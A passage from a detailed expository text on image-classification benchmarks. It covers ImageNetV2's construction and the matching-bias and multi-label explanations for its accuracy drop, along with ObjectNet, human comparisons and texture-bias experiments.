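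GPT-5.4 scores lower on the old labels than ResNet-50, a 2015 design that scores 76.1% in Beyer and colleagues' tables. But ResNet-50 learned the 1,000 classes from more than a million examples, while GPT-5.4 receives only their names. Language models' scores also depend heavily on the question format. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's older GPT-4o the same 625 photographs in several formats and marked its answers against the old labels. Given four options, it scored 99.6% when the wrong ones were random and 90.7% when they were classes that models often confuse with the right one. It scored about 75% when choosing from all 1,000 names.

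More than a quarter of the answers from LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, were not among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Its accuracy was 43.4% when these answers counted as errors and 52.7% when each was replaced with the closest name on the list. A language model's published ImageNet score therefore means little unless the format of the question is also given.

On 625 relabelled classes, which leave out most of the hard wildlife, Kisel and colleagues found that correcting the labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02 stayed at about 90%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. The group then showed annotators the photographs where the old label had proved wrong and GPT-4o's answer also differed from the new one. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

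Language models now help make the labels used to evaluate them. In the final round of checking, Volkov and colleagues' annotators saw suggestions from such models, which the paper acknowledges may have influenced their decisions. This could explain some of GPT-5.4's gain on the new labels, but probably not most of it, because GPT-4o had gained a similar six points on labels that annotators wrote before they saw any of its answers.

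## A second ImageNet test set built by the same recipe

Every model in the test against trained people lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, while no person lost as much as a percentage point. What this implies about the models depends on how Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2. By 2018, researchers had spent years comparing and tuning classifiers on the same 50,000 validation photographs, and the usual worry was that the scores had come to overstate how well the models would do on new ones. The cleanest check would have been a second random sample from the original collection, held back since 2012. As far as the group knew, nobody had kept one, so they collected new photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

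### Repeating the procedure

Recht and colleagues modeled their new test set on ImageNet's validation set because most published scores are measured on it and almost all of its photographs come from a single source, Flickr.

They searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms, starting with photographs from the year that began on 11 July 2012, the day after the final release of that year's contest data. They avoided the years ImageNet had drawn from because it might already contain the best pictures from those years, and the rest might include near-copies of pictures it already held. The drawback was that newer phones or fashions could make the later photographs different. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on a model trained on ImageNet, which would favour pictures that such models recognise. When a class had too few pictures, they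 extended the search by a year or widened the query as ImageNet's makers had done. They collected 208,145 candidates.

Next, workers on Mechanical Turk voted on the candidates in the same way as for ImageNet, 48 photographs at a time. At least ten workers judged each photograph. Every batch contained at least six original validation photographs in random positions, so the same workers voted on old and new photographs without knowing which were which. The original photographs had an average selection frequency (the share of yes votes) of 0.71.

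ImageNet's papers don't give the number of votes that each class required, and workers in 2018 might also have judged differently from those of 2010. So the group used selection frequency to match the new set to the old one. For each class, they sorted the original photographs into five bins, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and drew ten new photographs in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish photographs were between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones were too. They matched each class separately because selection frequencies differ a lot between classes. Workers accepted nearly all the African elephants, but they often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails.

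Finally, the authors reviewed the whole set, removing wrong labels and near-copies and drawing replacements for 33 rounds until nothing needed changing. In one round, about half the great white shark photographs showed statues or museum models, which are rarer in the original set, so the authors replaced some of them. They ran no classifier on the photographs until the set was complete. The review did not cause the later drop in classifier accuracy, because the unreviewed first version shows it too. The finished set had 10,000 photographs with an average selection frequency of 0.73, slightly above that of the originals. If selection frequency captures how easy a photograph is to recognise, the new set should have been no harder than the old.

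### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues then tested more than 60 models. They give the drop in top-1 accuracy as 11 to 14 points, though one or two of the strongest models lost slightly less.

| Model | Original set | Predicted by the line | New set | Drop, in points | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
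| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% | 11.9 | 23, 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 11.8 | 30, 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |

(AlexNet is the Toronto network of 2012. PNASNet and NASNet are networks that a search program designed.)

The predictions come from a straight line that the group fitted to the scores of all the networks:

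$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

For PNASNet, the line gives 1.11 × 82.9 − 20.2 = 71.8%, and the model scored 72.2%. In most cases, the line predicts a network's new score from its old one alone to within about a point.

The ranking barely changed. No model in the table moved by more than three places, and the two that moved most had nearly equal scores on the old photographs. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the old photographs and tied with it at 72.2% on the new ones, where each score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

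Top-5 accuracy fell too, from 96% to 90% for the best model. The 2013 contest winner had reached 89% on the old photographs and the 2014 winner 93%, so Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress.

### Where a drop could come from

A score can fall on new photographs for several unrelated reasons. To separate them, Recht and colleagues compare four error rates: $L_S$ on the old test set, $L_{S'}$ on the new one, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ on the unlimited sources from which each set is a sample. With the signs arranged so that a loss of accuracy is positive, the drop is

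$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Sampling error, the chance variation from which 10,000 photographs ended up in the new set, is too small to cause an 11-point drop. It shifts a score by at most one point either way at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99% confidence.

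The adaptivity gap is the part of the drop that comes from adaptive overfitting to the old photographs. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the two sources. Results from only one model are not enough to separate the two gaps, because only $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are measurable.

If designers had overfit to the old test set, the accuracy of later models should depend more on its particular photographs, because later designers had more earlier scores to learn from. If half of every improvement came from such overfitting, a ten-point gain on the old photographs would shrink to five points on the new ones, and a line fitted to the models' new accuracy against their old accuracy would have a slope of 0.5. The fitted slope was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19. AlexNet trailed PNASNet by 26.4 points on the old photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones, so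 the gains from six years of tuning on the validation set carried over in full.

This pattern does not rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse of the test set might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Another of their experiments makes that unlikely, at least for one network. They moved the validation photographs into the training data, held out 50,000 training photographs in their place, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. They did this five times with different held-out photographs. Top-5 accuracy on the five held-out groups was between 92.55% and 92.62%, against 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on the new set. If years of reuse had inflated the validation score by several points, the held-out groups should have scored lower. (The test isn't perfect, because designers also tune their models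 to learn the training photographs quickly and accurately.)

Luck in selecting the highest-scoring model is also too small to matter here. Near 80% accuracy, a score on 50,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 0.18 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good models would score about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. Designers can gain more than this by using the scores to guide their next attempt, but they would have had to gain nearly 20 times as much to explain the drop.

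It is less clear why reusing the test set so much did so little harm. Researchers may mostly pay attention to a new model when it beats the previous best, and so learn little about individual test photographs from each trial. Or the models may be too alike for selecting among them to do much damage, since their designers train them in similar ways on the same data. Recht and colleagues say their results give little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

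### Three test sets from one pool

The remaining explanation is the distribution gap, which the group preferred. They tested how much it could matter by drawing two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. For "Threshold0.7", they randomly chose ten photographs per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For "TopImages", they took the ten with the highest selection frequencies in each class. The set described so far, "MatchedFrequency", is the one people usually mean by ImageNetV2.

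| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

Recht and colleagues reviewed the labels of all three sets by hand. The photographs came from the same website and the same searches, and the same voters judged them. Yet average top-1 accuracy is about 14 points higher on TopImages than on MatchedFrequency. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few networks built to match it. Had they published only TopImages, readers would have concluded that ImageNet classifiers do slightly better on new photographs than on old ones. They could also have built a set on which models scored even lower than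 on MatchedFrequency, because the pool held enough hard but correctly labeled photographs.

Oddly, the models scored 3.2 points lower on Threshold0.7 than on the original test set, even though workers accepted its photographs more often (0.85 against 0.71 on average). Apparently the new photographs were harder for the models than old ones with the same measured selection frequency.

### Matching by noisy votes

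Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason for this in the matching step, which they explain with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone who wants coins from B that match those in A flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,000 passes. Those ten flips can't distinguish the coins that passed from the coins in A, but ten more flips will, because the fair coins will average five heads.

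A selection frequency based on ten votes also depends partly on luck. A photograph that 60% of all workers would accept still gets eight or more yes votes out of ten about 17% of the time. The Flickr candidates included many mediocre pictures, so a good share of those with eight votes had a true selection frequency below 80%. This was less common among the original photographs, because they had already passed a round of voting years earlier and fewer of them were mediocre. Pairing old and new photographs with equal votes therefore gives a new set with lower true selection frequencies than the old one, even though each vote count is a fair measurement.

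To show how the size of the effect depends on the number of voters, Engstrom and colleagues use a simplified model. They suppose that true selection frequencies $s$ in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, which is a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The original photographs follow a similar curve that leans higher, with parameters $\alpha + 1$ and $\beta$. If $n$ workers vote on each candidate and the matching uses their votes, the frequencies in the new set follow a mixture of the two curves:

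$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{orig}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With ten voters and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the new set looks as if 71% of it came from a source just like the original and 29% came straight from the unfiltered pool. In this example, true selection frequency averages 0.60 for the original images, 0.50 for the pool and 0.57 for the new set. Forty voters would reduce the pool's share to 9%, but no finite number would eliminate it.

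Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the vote with new workers, showing 40 of them each photograph in ImageNetV2 and in part of the original validation set. The original photographs averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. The new photographs, which had been two points ahead in the first round of voting, were now 4.5 points behind.

These workers were more generous than the earlier ones, probably because the group admitted only people with a good record on the site. But the bias also appears in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected, so the change of workers may not explain the reversal by itself. When Engstrom's group repeated the matching with five votes per photograph instead of ten, the drop in model accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the votes is responsible. They also chose photographs using five votes and checked the result against the remaining votes.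 The first five had overstated the average selection frequency of the chosen photographs by two to three points.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated in three ways how the models would have scored if the matching had worked.

| Method | Remaining drop in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting by the 40 new votes | 5.7 points |
| Reweighting, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
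| Fitted model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

Reweighting counts some of the new photographs more heavily than others, so that their selection frequencies match those of the originals. A selection frequency measured from forty votes is still noisy, so reweighting removes too little of the bias. The jackknife recalculates the result with one vote left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate how much bias remains. In the last method, the group fitted smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to the models' accuracy at each frequency, then calculated the drop in accuracy from those curves.

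The first correction relies on the fewest assumptions and removes half the drop. The further reduction from 5.7 to 3.6 points depends on the statistical modelling, although two different methods both point to a further reduction. Accounting for two biases that the group left out would probably shrink the drop more. Some workers say yes more readily than others, whatever the picture, which adds noise to the votes. Also, two groups of workers, at different times and possibly with different ideas of what counts as a throne or a nail, approved the original photographs, while only one group approved the new ones.

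The models did misname these photographs, but matching bias changes what the 11.7-point drop means. Recht and colleagues had suggested that the new set was slightly harder, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how it became harder despite the matching. Their correction refutes the interpretation that models lose 11 points on photographs just as clear as the originals. They also attribute 8.1 points of accuracy to a shift of only 4.5 points in average selection frequency, which confirms how sensitive the models are to the choice of pictures.

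The evidence still counts against adaptive overfitting after the correction, but less strongly. The slope is now 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer gain more on the new photographs than on the old ones. At the low end of that range, a ten-point improvement on the old set would bring 9.2 points on the new one. That leaves room for a little overfitting, but not enough to explain much of the original drop.

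### Photographs with several right names

Selection frequency is only a rough guide to what is difficult for a model. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compares it with the accuracy of a ResNet-50, class by class. Classes with higher selection frequencies mostly have higher accuracy, but there are exceptions. Images that contain several objects may be one reason. Nearly every worker will accept "desk" for a photograph of a cluttered desk, but a model that answers "monitor" is marked wrong under top-1 scoring.

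Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (December 2024, since revised) that pictures with more than one valid label account for much of the drop. They tested 315 models on both sets, and top-1 accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 of the models it was below one point. They explain this by the larger share of such pictures in ImageNetV2, which they put at about 48%, compared with 16% in the original set.

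Those two percentages come from different procedures. For the original photographs, the paper uses the labels of Beyer and colleagues, who left about half of the pictures unreviewed, so these could not gain a second label, and offered workers at most eight proposals for each of the others. The ImageNetV2 labels come from Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*. Two annotators reviewed every photograph, choosing from 20 proposals by EVA-02. For 6,425 of the 10,000 photographs, they either disagreed or left out the original label, so a more experienced annotator revised the result. Longer lists of proposals and fuller review will produce more second labels in any set of photographs.

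Shankar and colleagues, whose figures Anzaku and colleagues cite, had judged 1,000 photographs from each set by the same procedure. They found several valid labels for 30.0% of the original pictures and 34.4% of the new ones, a difference of 4.4 points rather than 32. Other counts for the original set range from 18% to a third, depending on how thoroughly the annotators looked, so 16% is probably too low.

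The size of this difference determines how much of the accuracy drop can be explained by pictures with several valid names. Suppose, for illustration, that a model matches the recorded label 30 points less often on these pictures than on pictures with one valid name. If their share is 32 percentage points higher among the new photographs, top-1 accuracy falls by 0.32 × 30, or about 9.6 points, which is most of the observed drop. If their share is only 4.4 points higher, accuracy falls by about 1.3 points.

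Unequal labelling also distorts the score that accepts any valid name. A guess is more likely to be right when a photograph has more names on its list, and the new photographs have longer lists, which alone would narrow the gap between the sets. This problem doesn't affect the figures from Shankar and colleagues, because the same reviewers drew up the lists for both sets, and the models they tested still lost roughly five to eight points. Accepting every valid name therefore shrinks the drop by only perhaps a quarter to a half.

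Anzaku and colleagues also propose a stricter measure that requires a model to find all the valid labels of a picture. It groups photographs by their number of labels and gives each group equal weight. On this measure the drop is between 0 and 6 points, but that range is hard to interpret because the actual calculation must have differed from the formula in the paper. The formula gives credit for each of the 1,000 classes that a model correctly leaves out, so almost any model should score above 98%, but the paper lists scores of 67% to 75% for its best models on a set of artificial collages.

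The paper's conclusion claims more than its results support. The results section reports that a difference between the two sets remains among pictures with equal numbers of labels, and that multi-label pictures therefore don't explain the whole drop. Yet the conclusion says that models do "equally well or even better" on ImageNetV2, on average.

In the relabelling project, each extra point of top-1 accuracy among 57 strong models brought only about 0.58 points when any valid name counted, much as Beyer and colleagues had found on the original photographs. ImageNetV2 could not test this because its labels came from the same recipe as the original ones, so a model that had learned the recipe's labelling habits kept its advantage.

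### The same experiment on CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". They chose 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that its makers had used, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. Later models again kept their lead over earlier ones, and each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with an extra 1.69 points on the new one, on average. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

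Neither of the proposed explanations fits this result well. One author picked the pictures by hand and another checked them, so noisy crowd votes could not have caused a bias, though picking from what the original makers had left behind could have caused others. And a tiny picture of a frog seldom has a second correct name among the ten classes. The new pictures were not obviously different from the old ones either. A network trained to tell them apart was right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Nine graduate students who labelled the pictures that models most often got wrong did about as well on the new ones as on the old.

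### What the trained people add

The two explanations for the ImageNetV2 drop can't simply be added, because a cluttered photograph may have both several valid names and a low selection frequency. Nobody has yet applied both corrections at once, and the drop that remained could be close to zero or several points. The full 11 points is therefore not a safe estimate of how much accuracy a classifier loses on new photographs of the same quality.

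People and models were tested on the same photographs, so the comparison between them holds whether or not matching bias made the new ones harder. If it did, the effect was not noticeable for trained people, who could study a picture for as long as they liked. Extra objects in the photographs can't explain the difference either, because that test accepted every valid name.

The ranking of the models also holds under either explanation. After their correction, Engstrom and colleagues still find that accuracy on the new photographs rises linearly with accuracy on the old ones, so a researcher who chose the clearly better of two networks on the old set would have chosen correctly for the new one.

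Claims about the level of accuracy, including those made in 2015, are less well supported. The residual networks of December 2015 had a top-5 error 1.53 points lower than Karpathy's, but models' average top-5 accuracy differs by ten points between MatchedFrequency and TopImages, two sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

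## ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual poses

While Recht and colleagues tried to follow ImageNet's collection process as closely as possible, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately changed the source of the photographs in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph objects at home, with the object's position, the camera angle and the room assigned at random. The test set has 50,000 photographs, as many as ImageNet's validation set, in 313 classes. The ImageNet classifiers they tested scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of objects.

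### Photographs taken to order

ImageNet's photographs are ones people chose to post online, so most of its chairs stand upright in rooms where chairs are usually found, rather than lying on their backs in bathrooms. A classifier can use these regularities as shortcuts. ImageNetV2's new photographs came from Flickr and have the same regularities, so the test set could not show whether a classifier relied on them.

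Barbu and colleagues dealt with this by randomly assigning each object's rotation, room and camera angle. A worker on Mechanical Turk saw ten class names, picked an object they had at home, and continued the task on a phone. The instructions described the object in a few words and almost never included a picture, because an example would have steered people toward objects that looked like it. An animation showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from its usual position into one of 50 rotations. The worker took the object to the assigned room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), turned it to match the box, and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees.

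The group received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and discarded nearly half. In 23% of the submissions, the worker had photographed a picture of the object on a screen. The group removed these because models recognise them very easily. Reviewers kept any photograph that did not clearly break the instructions, so ObjectNet includes difficult pictures of the kind that ImageNet's voting screened out.

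Workers matched the randomly assigned rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are hard to balance on end. The classes exclude living things and objects too large to move or too dangerous to handle. ObjectNet is easier than ImageNet in some ways, since the object is usually near the centre of the picture and rarely hidden.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using it to adjust the parameters of any model. Anyone who posts one of its pictures must add a one-pixel red border, which helps researchers search for copies that have ended up in training sets. These rules make it harder for a model to learn the test set's peculiarities, but researchers can still choose among models by their ObjectNet scores, so adaptive overfitting remains possible.

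### The drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet-A and PNASNet. They used only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, which are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet was about the same for top-1 and top-5.

AlexNet and NASNet-A lost a similar number of points on ObjectNet but kept very different shares of their accuracy. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Objectnet*, a public list of scores, gives AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 6.8% and NASNet-A's as 35.8%. On the full ImageNet validation set they score 56.5% and 82.5%, so AlexNet kept about 12% of its accuracy and NASNet-A kept 43%. Barbu and colleagues stressed that the gap showed no sign of closing, but these scores also show progress. From AlexNet to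 NASNet-A, accuracy rose by 26 points on ImageNet and 29 on ObjectNet. As with ImageNetV2, the newer network stayed ahead even though accuracy fell.

Accuracy also varied widely by class. ResNet-152 correctly identified 60% to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. A difference in definition may explain the low accuracy on plates. ImageNet took that class from a WordNet entry for a main course served on a plate, which does not describe an empty plate.

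### Rotation, viewpoint and background

To measure the effects of background, viewpoint and rotation separately, Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings of each within every class by ResNet-152's accuracy. They then averaged the accuracy at each rank across classes, grouping every class's best background together, then every class's second best, and so on. The best and worst settings differed by 15 points for background, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. The researchers concluded that all three controls matter, and that choosing only the favourable settings would mostly restore the accuracy seen on ImageNet.

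This method exaggerates the effects, because ranking noisy scores produces a gap even when the true accuracies are equal. A shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per background. If the network's true accuracy were 29% (its average) on every background, chance alone would still separate the best of the four backgrounds from the worst by about 15 points in a typical class, which is the entire reported gap. For the three viewpoints, chance would produce about 10 of the 15 points. Both estimates are somewhat high, since scores vary less in very easy and very hard classes, but chance could still explain so much of the gaps that the separate effects are unknown. Barbu and colleagues could have avoided the problem by using half the photographs to pick the best settings and the other half to measure accuracy.

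They also made a one-time exception to their own licence and retrained ResNet-152's last layer on ObjectNet photographs.

| ObjectNet photographs per class used in training | Top-1 accuracy on the shared classes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

Training on eight examples per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on 11 other datasets, compared with 10 on ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues took this as evidence that the difficulty comes from the controls and not from a superficial property of the pictures. But retraining the last layer only changes how a network weighs the patterns it already detects, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network would do if all its layers were trained on such photographs. Training on 16 photographs per class also raised accuracy by 16 points, more than a third of the original drop, so a few examples were enough to overcome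 some of the difficulty.

### Clutter and bounding boxes

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the ImageNet networks had learned from pictures that mostly show one object, often close up, but that Barbu and colleagues had tested them on whole scenes with other things in view. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Barbu and colleagues had also tested three of the six, AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

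In Borji's own tests, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. One network's accuracy on bananas went from 27% to 70%. However, his scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not use altered copies of each test picture, a common way to raise accuracy. Compared with the published scores, the gain from cropping was only 10 to 15 points.

| Comparison with whole ImageNet photographs | Drop, in points |
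|---|---|
| Whole ObjectNet photographs, as published | 40 to 45 |
| Cropped ObjectNet photographs, as Borji measured | 25 to 35 |
| Cropped photographs, if the published scores rose by a further 30 points | at least 15 |

The middle row comes from the peer-reviewed version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021). The last row is Borji's best case for the networks, a figure nobody had measured. He agreed with Barbu and colleagues that the networks do badly on ObjectNet.

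It is less clear why cropping helps. Cropping removes other objects that may have valid names, makes the labelled object larger, and removes most of the assigned background, one of the three things ObjectNet was designed to vary. Borji blamed clutter, but he acknowledged in 2020 that he had not counted the objects, and Barbu and colleagues describe many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, read his result as a sign that networks depend on typical backgrounds. Their own experiments suggest that backgrounds can do harm even when networks don't depend on them in this way. When they trained networks to tell dog breeds apart, a task where the background should have little to do with the breed, cropping out the background let the networks learn more from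 the same number of photographs.

Borji also compared cropped ObjectNet photographs with uncropped ImageNet ones. If cropping would also raise ImageNet scores, the drop in accuracy on isolated objects is larger than 25 to 35 points.

Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, later tested two programs built to find and name objects in busy scenes, where clutter should not be a problem for them. On COCO, the standard test of everyday scenes, EfficientDet had an average precision of 51.2, a score out of 100 for both locating and naming objects. On 5,875 ObjectNet photographs, it scored 23.9. DetectoRS fell from 49.1 to 20.3. Borji had marked only one object per photograph, so the programs may have lost credit for correctly finding others, but the drops were so large that clutter is unlikely to have been the whole problem.

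The original finding therefore still holds, but the drop is smaller. Networks trained on ImageNet alone lose roughly 25 to 35 points on ObjectNet even with the object singled out, more than twice the uncorrected drop on ImageNetV2. It is uncertain how much of this loss is due to unusual poses. While drawing his boxes, Borji found wrong labels, a hammer in deep shadow, and pet food containers that a person could identify only by reading the packaging. He did not report how many such cases there were.

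### People on the same photographs

As with ImageNetV2, tests on people can show whether the photographs are just harder to recognise. Barbu and colleagues reported a preliminary figure of about 95% for seven annotators. The annotators had to say which objects were in the scene, so, as Borji pointed out, the figure isn't comparable with a model's single guess about one object.

*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better comparison. The group, which included several of ObjectNet's makers, took 2,500 photographs each from ObjectNet and ImageNet, in 50 shared classes, and cropped them all around the object. Viewers saw a photograph for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further visual processing, and then chose from 50 class names. After discarding faulty images, the group had about 200,000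 answers on 4,771 photographs.

People did about equally well on the two sets. The sets also had a similar mix of easy and hard pictures, judged by how many viewers got each one wrong. This is good evidence that the models' drop in accuracy does not come from ObjectNet having more pictures that nobody could recognise, which Borji's examples might suggest. Twelve people tested in a laboratory were nearly 100% accurate when they had 10 seconds, while online workers scored about ten points lower, probably because they were more distracted.

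The viewers had an easier task than the models in the original study. They chose from 50 names that the group had picked to be dissimilar, and cropping had removed the clutter. But both conditions applied equally to the ImageNet photographs, so they can't explain why people showed no gap between the sets.

Unusual poses may slow people down more than they reduce accuracy. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), which used different pictures, viewers saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, 150 milliseconds, or as long as they liked. In pilot tests, performance at the two short durations was between chance and perfect. With no time limit, viewers took 2.0 seconds on average, and the researchers describe the task as very easy.

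### Scores since 2019

According to HyperAI's list, the best ObjectNet scores have more than doubled since the original study. The newer models in this selection were all trained on far more pictures than the 1.3 million in ImageNet's training set.

| Model | Year | Training pictures | ObjectNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | ImageNet | 6.8% |
| Inception-v4 | 2016 | ImageNet | 32.2% |
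| NASNet-A | 2018 | ImageNet | 35.8% |
| ALIGN | 2021 | more than a billion, with captions | 72.2% |
| LiT | 2021 | billions, with labels or captions | 82.5% |
| CoCa | 2022 | billions, with labels or captions | 82.7% |
| EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ | 2023 | about two billion, with captions | 79.6% |

Without further training on ImageNet's labels, CoCa scored 86.3% on ImageNet, 3.6 points above its ObjectNet score. LiT scored 85.2% on ImageNet, a gap of 2.7 points. For models like these, most of the original gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy has closed. CoCa's higher ImageNet score of 91.0%, which would put its gap at about eight points, comes from a version that was further trained on ImageNet's labels.

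The comparison is approximate because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, and ObjectNet shares only 113 of them. HyperAI's list also omits the test conditions, such as whether a model chose from all 1,000 ImageNet names or only the 113 shared ones. GPT-4o's results on ImageNet showed how much having fewer names to choose from can raise a score. The highest score on HyperAI's list dates from 2022 and may no longer be the record, since developers of large vision models were still testing on ObjectNet in 2026.

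Training data probably contributed more to this progress than network design. Google trained its BiT networks on three datasets of different sizes. A separate list, HyperAI's *Image Classification On Objectnet Bounding*, gives their top-5 accuracy on Borji's cropped photographs. BiT-S, trained only on ImageNet's training set, scored 64.4%, slightly above ResNet-152's 61.5%. BiT-M, trained on about 14 million images, scored 76.0%, and BiT-L, trained on about 300 million, scored 85.1%.

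A model can have a small average gap between its ImageNet and ObjectNet scores but a larger gap on difficult pictures. Mayo and colleagues found that the gap grew as pictures became harder for people to recognise at a glance. In most model families, larger versions narrowed the gap on easy pictures but hardly at all on hard ones. CLIP, a family trained on captioned web pictures, was the exception and came closest to people. Mayo and colleagues estimated that nearly 90% of a model's score on either test comes from pictures that people find easy.

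## Altered images that show reliance on texture and background

ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in pose, camera angle, room, lighting and clutter all at once, so a low score on ObjectNet doesn't show which difference caused it. An experimenter can test one feature more directly by taking a photograph that a network classifies correctly, altering only that feature, such as the object's surface or the background, and running the network again. If the network's answer changes, it depended on that feature.

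In practice, no edit changes only one thing. Cutting an object out of its background leaves rough edges, and replacing its surface produces an image unlike any real photograph. A network may fail on such an image just because its training data contained nothing similar, so how much these experiments can show depends on their controls.

### A cat with elephant skin

Because the later layers of a convolutional network respond to parts of objects, researchers commonly assumed that such a network recognises a cat by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the alternative that texture, the repeating pattern of a surface such as fur or scales, matters more. (CNN is short for convolutional neural network.)

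Researchers used style transfer to make pictures in which shape and texture suggest different classes. A program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout matches one picture and its surface patterns match another. Given a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, it produces a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 classified the cat photograph as "tabby cat" and the skin close-up as "Indian elephant". It also classified the combined picture as "Indian elephant", and none of its top three classes for that picture was a cat.

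The group made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks had named correctly, so a network's answer to a cue-conflict image could not result from an inability to recognise the original object or texture. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The group told them that there were no right or wrong answers.

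To summarise the answers, the group calculated each viewer's shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape} + \text{answers that match the texture}}$$

Suppose a network labels 200 cue-conflict images. It gives the shape's class for 30 of them, the texture's class for 90, and some other class for 80. Its shape bias is 30 / (30 + 90), or 25%. The 80 other answers don't count, so shape bias doesn't measure how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. Many of the cue-conflict images were hard for both people and networks.

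| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

AlexNet has the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the four networks but the highest shape bias, so higher accuracy did not make the networks' answers more like people's.

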